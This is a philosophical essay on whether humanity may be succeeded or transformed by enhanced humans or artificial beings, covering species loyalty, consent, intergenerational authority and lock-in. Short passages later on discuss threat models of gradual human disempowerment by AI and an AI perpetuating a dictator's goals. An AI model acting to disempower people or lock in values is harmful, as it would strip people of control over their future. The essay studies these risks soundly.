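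To show how such a bias might work, Quigley imagines a conservative who treats familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they are. He thinks a multiplier of 3 would be indefensible. In the earlier example, where each human life scored 6 and each artificial life 9, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the human score to 7.2. With equal numbers of humans and artificial beings, replacement would then have the higher expected total only if the artificial beings were more than 80 per cent likely to be conscious (7.2/9), compared with 67 per cent without the multiplier. A moderate conservative would therefore be slower than Shiller to accept replacement, but might still accept it.

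People can also be attached to bad things. Quigley's example is suburban housing, which he thinks has turned out unjust and bad for the climate. Residents who grew attached to their way of life when it seemed harmless did nothing wrong, and giving it up would hurt them, but justice may still require it. Unlike Cohen, Quigley counts attachment to unjust arrangements as a form of conservatism, though an unjustified one.

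Because these reasons come from people's attachments, they weaken as the attachments do. People alive today may be attached to human life as they know it, but their distant descendants will be attached to whatever way of life they know. If human life changed slowly enough, no generation would have to give up much that it was used to, and Quigley's account would provide only a weak objection to the change, however far it eventually went.

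### Williams, Savulescu and the aliens

Critics of *speciesism* hold that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. Bernard Williams answered them in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death. He thought that nothing matters to the universe, humans included, and that we judge what matters to us from a human point of view. He also thought that people immediately understand "it's a human being" as a reason for helping someone. Racists, by contrast, rarely give someone's race as their whole reason. When challenged, they usually add a false claim about intelligence or character.

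Williams then imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive, study human history and conclude that this part of the universe would go better without us. He thought the only question left was which side we were on, and that a person who joined the aliens would have misunderstood what ethics is for.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines an alien invasion. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams, but they plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page, a founder of Google, would side with the humans. He also asks whether it would have been racist of a Native American not to want English colonists to wipe out his people.

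It clearly would not have been, but that may be because the colonists would have been murdering people, not because of loyalty to one's own kind. If humans set out to exterminate a peaceful species on another planet, many of us would side with that species. Williams's aliens have better motives, but they too would remove people who want to stay. To test whether species loyalty matters in itself, we need a case in which nobody wrongs anybody, such as the voluntary decline Shiller proposes. Intuitions about that case are much less clear.

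Savulescu replied to Williams in a 2009 essay subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?*, in which the gods are enhanced beings. He argues that species membership matters no more in itself than race does, and that a being's moral status depends on traits such as the ability to reason and to care about its own future. A posthuman could have these abilities at least as much as we do, and treating its interests as less important than ours would then be a prejudice.

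The dispute depends partly on whether belonging to a species is more like belonging to a family or a race. Members of a family usually share a life and depend on one another. Most humans will never meet, which makes the species look more like a race. But even if Williams is right that humans may be loyal to one another, loyalty has limits. A father may pay for piano lessons for his own daughter and not his neighbour's, but he may not steal the neighbour's piano. Similarly, loyalty might justify working to keep humanity going, but it would not justify denying rights to posthumans.

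### Why it matters to us that others come after

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler explains why people care whether humanity continues. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He then takes a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one dies early, but people have become infertile and nobody has been born for over twenty-five years.

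He argues from these cases that people would lose interest in much of what they value. Looking for a cure for cancer would seem less worthwhile, and so might writing history or reforming a government. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, since people know they will die and carry on with these projects anyway. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that love of humanity and a conservative attachment to what we value also give us reason to want people to come after us.

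Scheffler's cases compare a future with people to a future with nobody, so they do not settle whether the people have to be human. An anti-corruption reformer, for example, might prefer artificial successors who shared her aim over human descendants who admired bribery. Because Scheffler's argument is about what gives our projects their point, it supports the continuation of values better than the continuation of a species.

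### Love of one's own kind

In her post *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. She opposes succession anyway, because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

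Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement, as long as each generation descends from the one before and has its endorsement. She compares this to the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors. She likens replacement by AI to a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on every step.

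She says her preference is hardwired. One reader answered that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. Someone replied that aggression sabotages our other aims, while love of kin need not. The reader thought love of kin could do so too, if a world full of humans left no room for other minds capable of joy. He added that people might come to love artificial successors, and said he would want to meet them first.

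The reader is right that a feeling's biological origin does not justify it, but Panickssery's example shows that most people, on reflection, endorse loving their families and would think less of a man who was willing to exchange his children for better ones. It is harder to say how far such love extends. She loves her relatives because they are hers, and she allows that it would be strange to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. Her argument therefore gives each person a reason to protect their own family, and it supports protecting the species mainly because everyone's family belongs to it.

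### Measuring connectedness

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, tries to make this kind of partiality precise. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives a formula for the view that the AI Frontiers commentary recommends. A person or community with the pattern *u* of memories, relationships and traits should try to maximise

*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*).

Here *w*(*i*) is the well-being of an individual *i*, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is how connected that individual is to the pattern. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent who saves her own child from a fire instead of two strangers has made no mistake.

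Hendrycks suggests measuring connectedness by dividing a pattern into pieces of information and splitting the credit for each piece among everyone who carries it. For example, a community's pattern might have ten independent pieces of equal size, such as its language, its songs and its memories of particular people. Humans with a welfare of 6 carry all ten, so their total is 1 × 6 = 6. If artificial beings with a welfare of 9 replace them but carry only three pieces, the total falls to 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. This total is the same for a thousand beings or a trillion, because additional carriers only split the same credit into smaller shares. Hendrycks concludes that a community has no reason to replace itself with a vast population of strangers.

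However, the same arithmetic can also support replacement. If the artificial beings carried seven of the ten pieces, as successors brought up in human culture might well do, their total would be 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, more than the humans' 6.

The formula also implies that a child would lower the total if she carried only pieces that others already had and was slightly less happy than they were, because she would take a share of the credit. Few people would regard her birth as a loss to the community. Hendrycks acknowledges that there may be better ways to measure connectedness, and his general idea does not depend on this formula. He wants new minds to join society through particular roles and relationships, and he would restrict AIs' autonomy until they had done so.

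### Agar's argument, and Hughes's change of mind

Agar links value to species directly. He accepts moderate enhancement, which would raise people's abilities to levels within or near what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond that. Blackford reports that Agar's markers for the limit include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122.

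Agar's reason is *species-relativism*, the view that what is valuable for a being depends on what kind of being it is. On this view, human values fit human lives, so humans have no reason to want experiences that would make them into something else. In a reply excerpted in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom agrees that a thing is not valuable for us just because some posthumans would value it, and adds that posthumans could be mistaken. But he thinks posthumans might realise values we already hold, as with the unheard Bach mass.

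Species-relativism also seems to depend on the assumption that humans value staying human. Blackford recalls a similar exchange about mortality, in which Scheffler argued that an endless life would not be recognisably human. The philosopher Niko Kolodny asked in reply why people should not "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Even if all our values come from human nature, some of them, such as curiosity, may give us reasons to go beyond it.

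James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, was one of the four people Agar criticised in *Humanity's End* (2010). Hughes disagreed with him for fifteen years but partly changed his mind in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). Agar had feared that radically enhanced beings would see their interests as separate from ours and that, even if they were kind, we would live under a power we could not understand. Hughes now thinks this danger is real but comes from machine minds.

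He still expects human enhancement to be gradual. A woman might get a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, but she would still be someone's daughter, and would still vote, pay taxes and grieve. Enhanced people arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund. He argues that superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, and that even their makers do not understand them. So he wants a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which democratic states would examine the values and behaviour of machine minds and extend legal rights as the machines earned trust. He would admit beings that are prepared to live with us in rough equality, under moral codes that both sides can understand.

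This is a sensible standard, but it has little to do with species. Hughes calls the boundary between humans and posthumans arbitrary, and says billionaires, whose wealth gives them superhuman power, are the dangerous posthumans already here. He worries about domination by beings who do not share our interests. Humans can be such beings, and a machine that had earned trust might not be. He keeps Agar's political fear but drops most of the theory of value behind it.

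His contrast between people and machines also depends on how each arrives. Governments could in principle introduce machine minds slowly, while a rich family could enhance its children quickly and in secret.

### What the public thinks

Panickssery thinks it very likely that most people would not want AI to replace humanity. One of her readers guessed that no possible future would appeal to more than half the population. Neither cited a survey, and the better-known surveys on related subjects cover enhancement or extinction, not successors to humanity.

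In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips implanted in the brain to let people process information faster and more accurately. Thirteen per cent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 per cent thought it would be a bad one, and the rest were unsure. Opinion was evenly divided on editing babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease, with 30 per cent on each side. People seem to distinguish between kinds of enhancement rather than object to any change in the human body.

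A 2019 study by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Most thought humanity should prevent it, but they generally did not think it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and allowed humanity to recover. The researchers concluded that people were thinking mainly about the deaths and suffering rather than the long-term future that would be lost. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when told that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. This suggests that when people say they want to save humanity, many are thinking mostly of people alive now.

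### Existing people and different descendants

Protecting living people is different from preventing their descendants from being unlike them. If a company planned to take over a town's farmland for machines and leave the residents to starve, anyone who cared about the residents would have a reason to stop it. That reason would not depend on whether the machines were conscious or whether humanity was worth preserving.

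If some residents freely chose to have children with very different minds, and the children harmed no one, concern for the existing residents would be a much weaker objection. A neighbour who disliked the change would have to appeal to her attachment to human life as she knew it. That attachment could be a genuine reason, but the parents would have attachments too, and their children would have interests.

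Someone attached to present-day humanity is in a similar position to a woman who loves the dying language of her village. She has good reason to speak it to her children and to raise money for a school that teaches it. But her love does not entitle her to stop her neighbours from raising their children in another language. Once those children are born, she has the same reasons to protect them as anyone else in the village.

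## What makes the process of change legitimate?

Parents who raise their children in a new language make that choice for them, though this matters little because the children can learn the old language as adults. But parents who redesign a child's mind may be making a choice she can never undo, and if enough parents do it, people who did not want this will have to live in a society changed by it. Even if the resulting society is acceptable, some of the people affected could have a fair complaint about how it came about.

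### Consent and its gaps

A process of change is hard to fault if everyone affected has agreed to it, but people rarely get to agree to the changes that transform a society. Printing presses put scribes out of work without their consent, and a rule that gave everyone in their position a veto would have blocked most of the major changes in history. Consent matters most for what others do to a person's own body, mind and property, and much less for what happens to her surroundings.

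The people with the most at stake in the distant future cannot consent because they do not exist yet. One substitute is *presumed consent*. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger who is bleeding to death because almost anyone would agree to it. By the same reasoning, doctors may spare a future child a fatal disease but may not give her perfect pitch, since many people live happily without it. Another substitute is to ask the child at thirty whether she minds. But a woman whose parents picked genes for a placid temper will probably forgive them because she is placid, so her forgiveness is poor evidence that they did nothing wrong.

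Shiller used Parfit's non-identity problem to argue for replacement, but it also affects who can complain about a process of change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. In one, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and cure any cases they find. In the other, doctors test women who plan to conceive, and advise those with a temporary condition to wait two months. With either programme, a thousand children a year would be born healthy instead of disabled. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, a thousand disabled people a year can say that doctors would have cured them. If it cancels the preconception tests, just as many disabled children are born, but none of them can say this, because their mothers would have waited and had different children. Parfit still thought the two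 cancellations would be equally bad.

The same distinction applies to genetic technology. Editing an embryo probably changes a particular child, who may grow up to resent it, whereas testing a dozen embryos and implanting one affects which child is born without changing anyone. Over several generations, almost any large policy also affects who is born, as in the earlier example of burning coal. So most inhabitants of a transformed society will owe their existence to the transformation, and few will be able to say it left them worse off.

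A decision can wrong people who would not exist without it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for money, to conceive a child and hand it over to a rich man as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the contract. Most people think the couple act wrongly, and a natural explanation is that a person has a claim to freedom regardless of how she came to exist.

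Whoever makes successors has to respect the claims they will have once they exist. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that such claims need not depend on consciousness. On their view, an AI system with a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life would be a person, "a self-authenticating source of valid claims", even if it felt nothing. They do not think any current system qualifies or that one will arise spontaneously, and they want states and AI companies to decide deliberately whether to create one. If they are right, a company that built such persons to be content with servitude could not excuse itself by saying that those persons would otherwise never have existed.

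### Designing other people

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that parents who choose their child's genes can damage her freedom even if she turns out healthy and talented. His objection does not assume that nature is sacred. Pugh finds two arguments in it in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015).

Parents who pay for musical genes presumably expect a musician. Their daughter may be glad of the gift, but if she wants to farm instead, hers would be what Habermas calls a dissonant case. Ordinary children often rebel against their parents' plans, but Habermas thinks rebellion would be harder for her because the plan she rejects is part of her body.

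The other argument is about *natality*, the fact of having been born. Habermas thinks that because other people do so much to make us who we are, we can see ourselves as authoring our own lives only if something about us came before their influence. Genes assigned by chance meet this condition, since nobody chose them. If parents choose their daughter's genes, she can find nothing about herself that came before their influence, and she may be unable to regard herself as their equal.

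The usual reply is that parents have always shaped their children without asking. A boy who grows up speaking only Welsh, attends chapel twice on Sundays and gets a violin at three has agreed to none of it. Habermas answers that upbringing is a kind of communication, so the boy can argue with his father at fifteen and leave the chapel at eighteen. He has no such way to respond to a choice his parents made about his genes.

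That is a real difference, but it is smaller than Habermas's argument requires. A three-year-old cannot answer back either, and severe neglect in infancy can do lasting harm that no later argument undoes. Some genetic changes might also make answering back easier. According to *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, Habermas accepts that his argument would fail if an alteration gave the child more choices in life. A better memory, for instance, would be useful to both a farmer and a violinist.

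Critics also accuse Habermas of assuming that genes fix a person's character. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that Habermas is concerned with how people understand themselves, and wants to preserve the way human traits come about rather than any particular trait. On this reading, his argument doesn't require genes to fix character. But Wienmeister also quotes Habermas's concession that knowing one was designed "does not necessarily result in self-alienation". If many designed people would feel at home in themselves, the chance that some would not is a reason for caution, but parents who push a child to excel at the violin have a similar reason to be cautious.

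Habermas allows parents to remove genes for terrible diseases because they can presume the child's consent. Pugh objects that a child cured as an embryo also has genes that somebody chose, so by the natality argument she too should be unable to see herself as the author of her life. Habermas could reply that a cure imposes nobody's values, but health is itself a value, and some deaf parents do not regard deafness as an affliction. Pugh's objection weakens the natality argument more than the argument from presumed consent. Presumed consent suggests a workable rule, that parents may make changes almost any child would want, whatever she went on to do.

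Habermas's objection does not apply to adults who modify their own genes, as the same review notes, so it also leaves open one route to a posthuman society. A population could change itself a great deal in this way before it had to decide anything for its children.

### Changing what people value

Technology can also change what people care about. In *1. Premise one*, part of an essay series on value change, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. She also claims that the way someone's values change can make the change legitimate or illegitimate, whether or not the new values are good.

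Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until an algorithm starts recommending one jazz video after another, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

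All three end up with the same harmless taste, yet something has gone badly wrong in Elsa's case. Ammann thinks the cases differ in how far each person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology to keep her from leaving. Finley's case falls in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the algorithm largely for profit, and such systems can encourage compulsive use.

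This account can distinguish persuasion from manipulation without deciding who is right. A vegetarian who shows a friend around a slaughterhouse gives him something to think about, and he can check her facts or change the subject. If she secretly drugs his coffee to make meat taste foul, she bypasses his judgement, even if vegetarianism is correct.

Education is a harder case, because a six-year-old pupil cannot direct the process or leave it. We could ask whether the teaching leaves her better able to revise what she was taught later in life. Teaching her to read does, because she can then find the school's critics, but teaching her that doubt is a sickness does not, even if the school's other lessons are true. Many schools do some of both. Ammann offers her account as a starting point and still wants to test it on parenting and education.

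People sometimes have good reason to give up the power to stop. For example, a man who enters a clinic to overcome an addiction may ask the staff not to let him leave for a month, however much he begs. It seems fair to consider that he entered freely and that the month will end, although the arrangement would look illegitimate if judged only by whether he could turn back on day ten. If a society bound itself forever, the restriction would have no such end.

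The account would also sometimes rule out changes for the better. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war. She thinks this loss is worth bearing because giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. That is plausible, since someone with worse aims might also have such a button.

### The price of refusing

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and few people would disagree, but the absence of force is a low standard for what counts as voluntary. Suppose an employer offers its clerks a brain implant and dismisses those who decline. If they can easily find similar work elsewhere, their choice is fairly free. If every employer in the country does the same, a clerk with two children and rent to pay has hardly any choice, even though nobody has used force.

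How much a person loses by refusing therefore depends on how many others accept, and on who can afford to accept. The biologist Lee Silver predicted that rich parents would buy genetic advantages for their children until humanity split into two species, the "GenRich" and the "naturals". In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) dismiss the hope that everyone would get equal access. They estimate that fewer than ten per cent of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care. The naturals in Silver's world would not have refused genetic advantages, because they would never have been offered any.

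Risk would also fall unevenly. When Annas and colleagues wrote, only 3 to 5 per cent of attempts to clone animals led to a successful pregnancy, and a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. Practice might eventually make such methods safe for people, but the earliest children and the women who carried them would have borne the risks of that practice. The women could volunteer, as people do for drug trials, but the children could not. Most of the benefit would go to families who came later.

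### Who may decide for the species?

Annas and colleagues conclude that no scientist or company is entitled to decide to alter the human species. They think this decision, which they call "the most important decision we will ever make", should be made democratically by a body that represents everyone on the planet. Until then, they want a ban. Their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require every country that signed it to prohibit starting a pregnancy by cloning or with an embryo whose heritable genes someone has deliberately modified, with criminal penalties if necessary. No country could sign with reservations. Anyone who wanted to proceed would first have to persuade the world to change the law.

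Many governments already ban heritable genome editing. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a patient's descendants. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that the ban applies even when parents want to spare their children a lethal disease. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), an appeal for restraint, counted more than 50 countries with laws or regulations against heritable modification, 29 of which had ratified the convention. These laws did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

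A single scientist clearly should not decide this for everyone, but it is less clear that society should decide it for each family. A change that affects one child, such as removing a gene for a fatal disease, is much more a family's business than a change that could divide the species, yet the proposed treaty treats the two alike. The only existing body that Annas and colleagues suggest for making the decision democratically is the United Nations, many of whose member governments are unelected. The biotechnology writer Gregory Stock also argues that a ban would be unenforceable, since each country could profit by breaking it and capturing the market.

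### What the living may bind

Even a perfect vote of everyone alive would leave out everyone born later. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter from Paris in September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, where he held that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy what it yields without depleting it. The dead have no rights over the earth, he argued, so no generation can bind the next, any more than one independent nation can bind another. From French mortality tables he worked out that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should lapse after 19 years.

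Jefferson argued that the power to repeal old laws does not make a later generation free enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation make repealing a law much harder than letting it expire.

Jefferson's principle gives the living great freedom to change how they live, since they don't owe it to the dead to stay the same. But a heritable change in human nature is like a law that never expires and may be impossible to repeal. A generation could therefore redesign itself, but it would have much less right to redesign its successors.

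In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the dead leave benefits as well as debts. He wrote that a generation may borrow to repel an invasion that would have done harm for centuries, and can fairly leave part of the debt to those who benefit. He asked only that later generations' burdens not exceed what they had received. This seems right for some permanent changes too. The doctors who eradicated smallpox made a decision for every later generation, and people born since have generally not objected.

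Madison also defended *tacit assent*, the idea that people who do not object to the laws they inherit have accepted them. Without it, he thought, each new adult would have to agree expressly even to majority rule. Tacit assent is an attractive way to extend consent to people born later, but silence counts as assent only if they could have objected. It would not count if a society's founders had removed its members' ability to want anything else.

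Edmund Burke, writing in the same year against the French revolutionaries, thought the living had far less authority than Jefferson supposed. His *Reflections on the Revolution in France* describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, because its purposes take many generations to achieve. He argues that the living may not tear it apart on their "speculations of a contingent improvement" and that only dire necessity could justify doing so.

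Jefferson thought a nation could take back estates that earlier generations had given to the church forever, while Burke condemned the French assembly for seizing church property. Burke was right that a generation can ruin in a few years what takes much longer to rebuild. But the unborn, whom Burke counted as partners in society, cannot say what they want, so the living decide for them. People who are comfortable with things as they are can easily assume that the unborn would be too.

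In 1997 the member states of UNESCO adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which is not legally binding. Under Article 3, which is close to Burke's view, the living should strive to maintain and perpetuate humankind with respect for human dignity, and the nature and form of human life must not be undermined in any way. Article 2 is closer to Jefferson's view, since it calls on the living to make sure that future generations can choose their own political, economic and social systems. The two articles would conflict if a future generation freely chose to change the form of human life, though the declaration leaves open whether such a change always undermines it.

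### Ways out

The right to opt out of a change protects a minority that dislikes it now, while the ability to turn back protects other people. A village that refuses implants needs more than permission, because its members must still be able to earn a living, see a doctor and vote without them. Even then, opting out may not last. A couple can refuse to edit their children's genes, but their grandchildren may marry people with edited genes and have children who could inherit the edits.

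The ability to reverse a change protects the majority if it discovers it was wrong. A country could try an enhancement for thirty years on adults who could stop taking it, and make it heritable only if they were still glad of it at the end. It would also help if some willing people remained unaltered, so that others could compare. Otherwise a society might be technically able to reverse a change but have no one left who remembered why anyone would want to.

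Some changes will be impossible to reverse. A person who uploads their mind to a computer, for example, may leave no living body to return to. A permanent change can still be legitimate, as the eradication of smallpox was, but it requires much wider agreement and better evidence than a change that people can reverse a year later.

### A change nobody chose

All these safeguards depend on somebody deciding on the change, but a society can change completely through millions of small decisions, none of which is about the society as a whole.

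Suppose a safe, free treatment before birth makes children much better at concentrating and somewhat worse at play, idle talk and friendship. All families judge a child's life on the same scale, and where nobody has the treatment, every child scores 10. A treated child loses 2 points because of the harm to play, idle talk and friendship. Treatment also helps a child win a place at a good school, but the number of places is fixed, so another child must lose out. If *x* is the share of children who are treated, competition adds 6(1 − *x*) points to a treated child's score and takes 6*x* from an untreated child's.

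| Share of children treated | A treated child scores | An untreated child scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Almost all | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Whatever other families do, a treated child scores 4 points more than an untreated one. So every sensible family chooses treatment, and every child ends up with 8 points instead of 10. Nobody lied to the parents or forced them, and the treatment was free. Yet they have made their country less playful and less friendly, which none of them wanted.

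The same parents would vote for a ban, since 10 is better than 8, even though each would choose treatment if there were no ban. In this case a law that takes away an option gives people more control over what happens to them. A tax that lowered each family's payoff from treatment by more than 4 points would also work, but a promise to abstain would not, because any family could gain 4 points by breaking it.

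A ban would be a mistake if universal treatment also led to discoveries that improved everyone's life by 3 points, because every child would then score 11. So the parents need to know how much of the advantage comes from beating other children.

They may also have only one generation in which to act. Adults who had the treatment might care so little for idle talk that they would not see its absence as a loss. They would then see no reason to vote against the treatment, much as people with adaptive preferences stop missing what they cannot have.

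In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that something similar could happen to the whole species. He contrasts beings who spend some of their time on pursuits such as art, love and humour with beings who put everything into gaining resources and reproducing. If uploaded minds could copy themselves quickly, the second kind might soon outnumber the first. In one of his scenarios, minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient standard modules, until there is still plenty of activity but nobody left who is conscious of it. Each replacement could look like a sensible gain in productivity. Bostrom argues that we cannot trust evolution to keep what we value, though he does not claim that this scenario will happen.

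Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument about AI. Governments and companies have mostly had to take some account of people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work better, each organisation has a reason to rely more on AI and less on people, and people could gradually lose influence without a hostile machine or any single breakthrough. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such accounts assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may use the influence they have left to vote, strike or stop buying. As with the treated children, their chance to do so might not last.

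Everyone in these stories may have kept their promises and avoided force, so it is hard to say who did wrong. But the people affected still have a complaint, because they could never accept or refuse the change as a whole. They would have that power only if somebody could make rules for all the competitors at once. Bostrom's answer is a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which might be a democratic world government or a tyranny. Parents in one country can settle a contest over its school places with an ordinary law, but no national parliament has authority over a contest between countries' armies. Whoever gained the power to end that contest could also impose a future on everyone else.

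## What do people alive now owe to the transition?

People alive now will shape humanity's future through the laws they pass and the machines they build, even if nobody gains the power to choose that future for everyone. They can accept that their descendants may live in ways people today would hate, and still owe a good deal to the people the change affects.

The cotton weavers of Lancashire had a claim of this kind. In 1808 Parliament rejected a bill to give them a minimum wage. Over the next few decades power looms took over their trade and their earnings collapsed. Hardly any of them could vote. Few people today would undo the Industrial Revolution, and the weavers' great-grandchildren were much better off because of it. But the weavers did not live to enjoy that, and they could fairly complain that Parliament did so little for them.

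Such duties fall mainly on those who direct a change or profit from it. For example, a mill owner in 1808 owed the weavers more than a shepherd in Wales did.

### People living through the change

People need protection from the dangers of a transition while it is happening. At a hearing transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham, the British prime minister, said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that November than in the previous six months combined. A patient whose hospital loses her records in such an attack has a claim to better protection, whatever AI eventually does for medicine.

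People alive now also need a livelihood. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts that companies may have to slow or stop some uses of AI that threaten severe job losses (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). A generous pension would solve much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, complains that there are almost no good answers to how people would remain useful to one another once machines did the work.

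A pension also depends on the goodwill of whoever pays it. Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people may be unable to use one kind of influence to protect another. Voters could pass laws to protect wages, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use those profits to change the law and public opinion, and grow richer still. So people with an income but no real say in decisions may eventually lose the income too.

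People can have a real share in decisions only if they can understand what they are deciding. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". If no voter, journalist or minister could follow how the economy worked, elections might continue without giving anyone much control over it. Governments would then owe people explanations in addition to the vote.

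### People who come afterwards

A generation has no duty to preserve its way of life for its descendants. A farmer in 1700 would have wronged us by ruining the soil, but not by letting his sons stop taking off their hats to the squire.

People alive now owe later generations a decent start, including a planet they can live on, institutions that work, and minds capable of enjoying life and judging it for themselves. Because of the non-identity problem, this is better understood as a duty not to bring about certain kinds of life, such as contented servitude, than as a duty to avoid making particular individuals worse off. The duty also covers artificial beings if they can suffer or can have claims for some other reason.

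People alive now also owe their descendants an honest record. Without one, those descendants would be like the people in the city of recordings, who had nothing to compare their dormitories with. Keeping a library takes very few resources, and it matters most to descendants too different from us to guess what we were like.

### Keeping mistakes correctable

Previous generations were badly wrong about some important things, and ours probably is too. This is a reason to leave later people able to correct our mistakes, including mistakes about what they need. They can do that only if they can notice that something is wrong and have enough power to change it.

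Lock-in would take away one or both of these abilities. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares a society's values to molten glass, which people can shape only while it is hot. He worries that AI could fix those values permanently. Dictators have always died, and their successors have often relaxed their rule, but an AI with a dictator's goals could be copied from one computer to the next for as long as computers existed.

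Lock-in does not require a dictator. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could become "effectively irreversible" although nobody had planned it.

Lock-in restricts later voters, but some kinds also protect their ability to change things. The American constitution of 1787 ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. The German constitution of 1949, by contrast, rules out amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. German voters can still change almost everything else, and they would lose that power if democracy ended. People may therefore have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the *lock-in paradox*.

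### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, and then take a long time to work out what sort of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the *long reflection*. Most people would still spend most of their time on their ordinary lives. Redesigning human nature is an obvious step to put off until afterwards.

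MacAskill doubts that anything quite like this will happen, but he treats it as an ideal worth approximating. He wants a world in which many moral outlooks can coexist and people can move between them, so that better ideas can win by argument.

Competition is the main practical obstacle to slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they cannot safely slow down on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

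Hanson raised a different objection in a 2021 blog post, about who would govern the reflection. He argued that small local choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would therefore take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, and the policy would have caused the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

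This is a good reason not to try to stop every irreversible change, but a weaker one against postponing a few specific steps. In 1959 twelve countries signed a treaty that froze their disputes over who owned Antarctica, and a 1991 agreement banned mining there and allowed for a review after 2048. They did this without a world government, and scientists kept working in the meantime. But nobody had a profitable mine in Antarctica to close, and companies that expect to earn trillions from AI will be much harder to hold back.

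Somebody would also have to decide when people had reflected enough. As Carlsmith argued, people who start with different views may never agree, so waiting for unanimity could mean waiting forever. A fixed date, as in the Antarctic agreement, at least gives those who want change a time when they can press for it.

### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows when a delay is worthwhile. A country is considering a treatment that would permanently alter the minds of all its descendants. On a scale that counts everyone affected, there is a 60 per cent chance that the treatment is worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −100. Acting now has an expected value of

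0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

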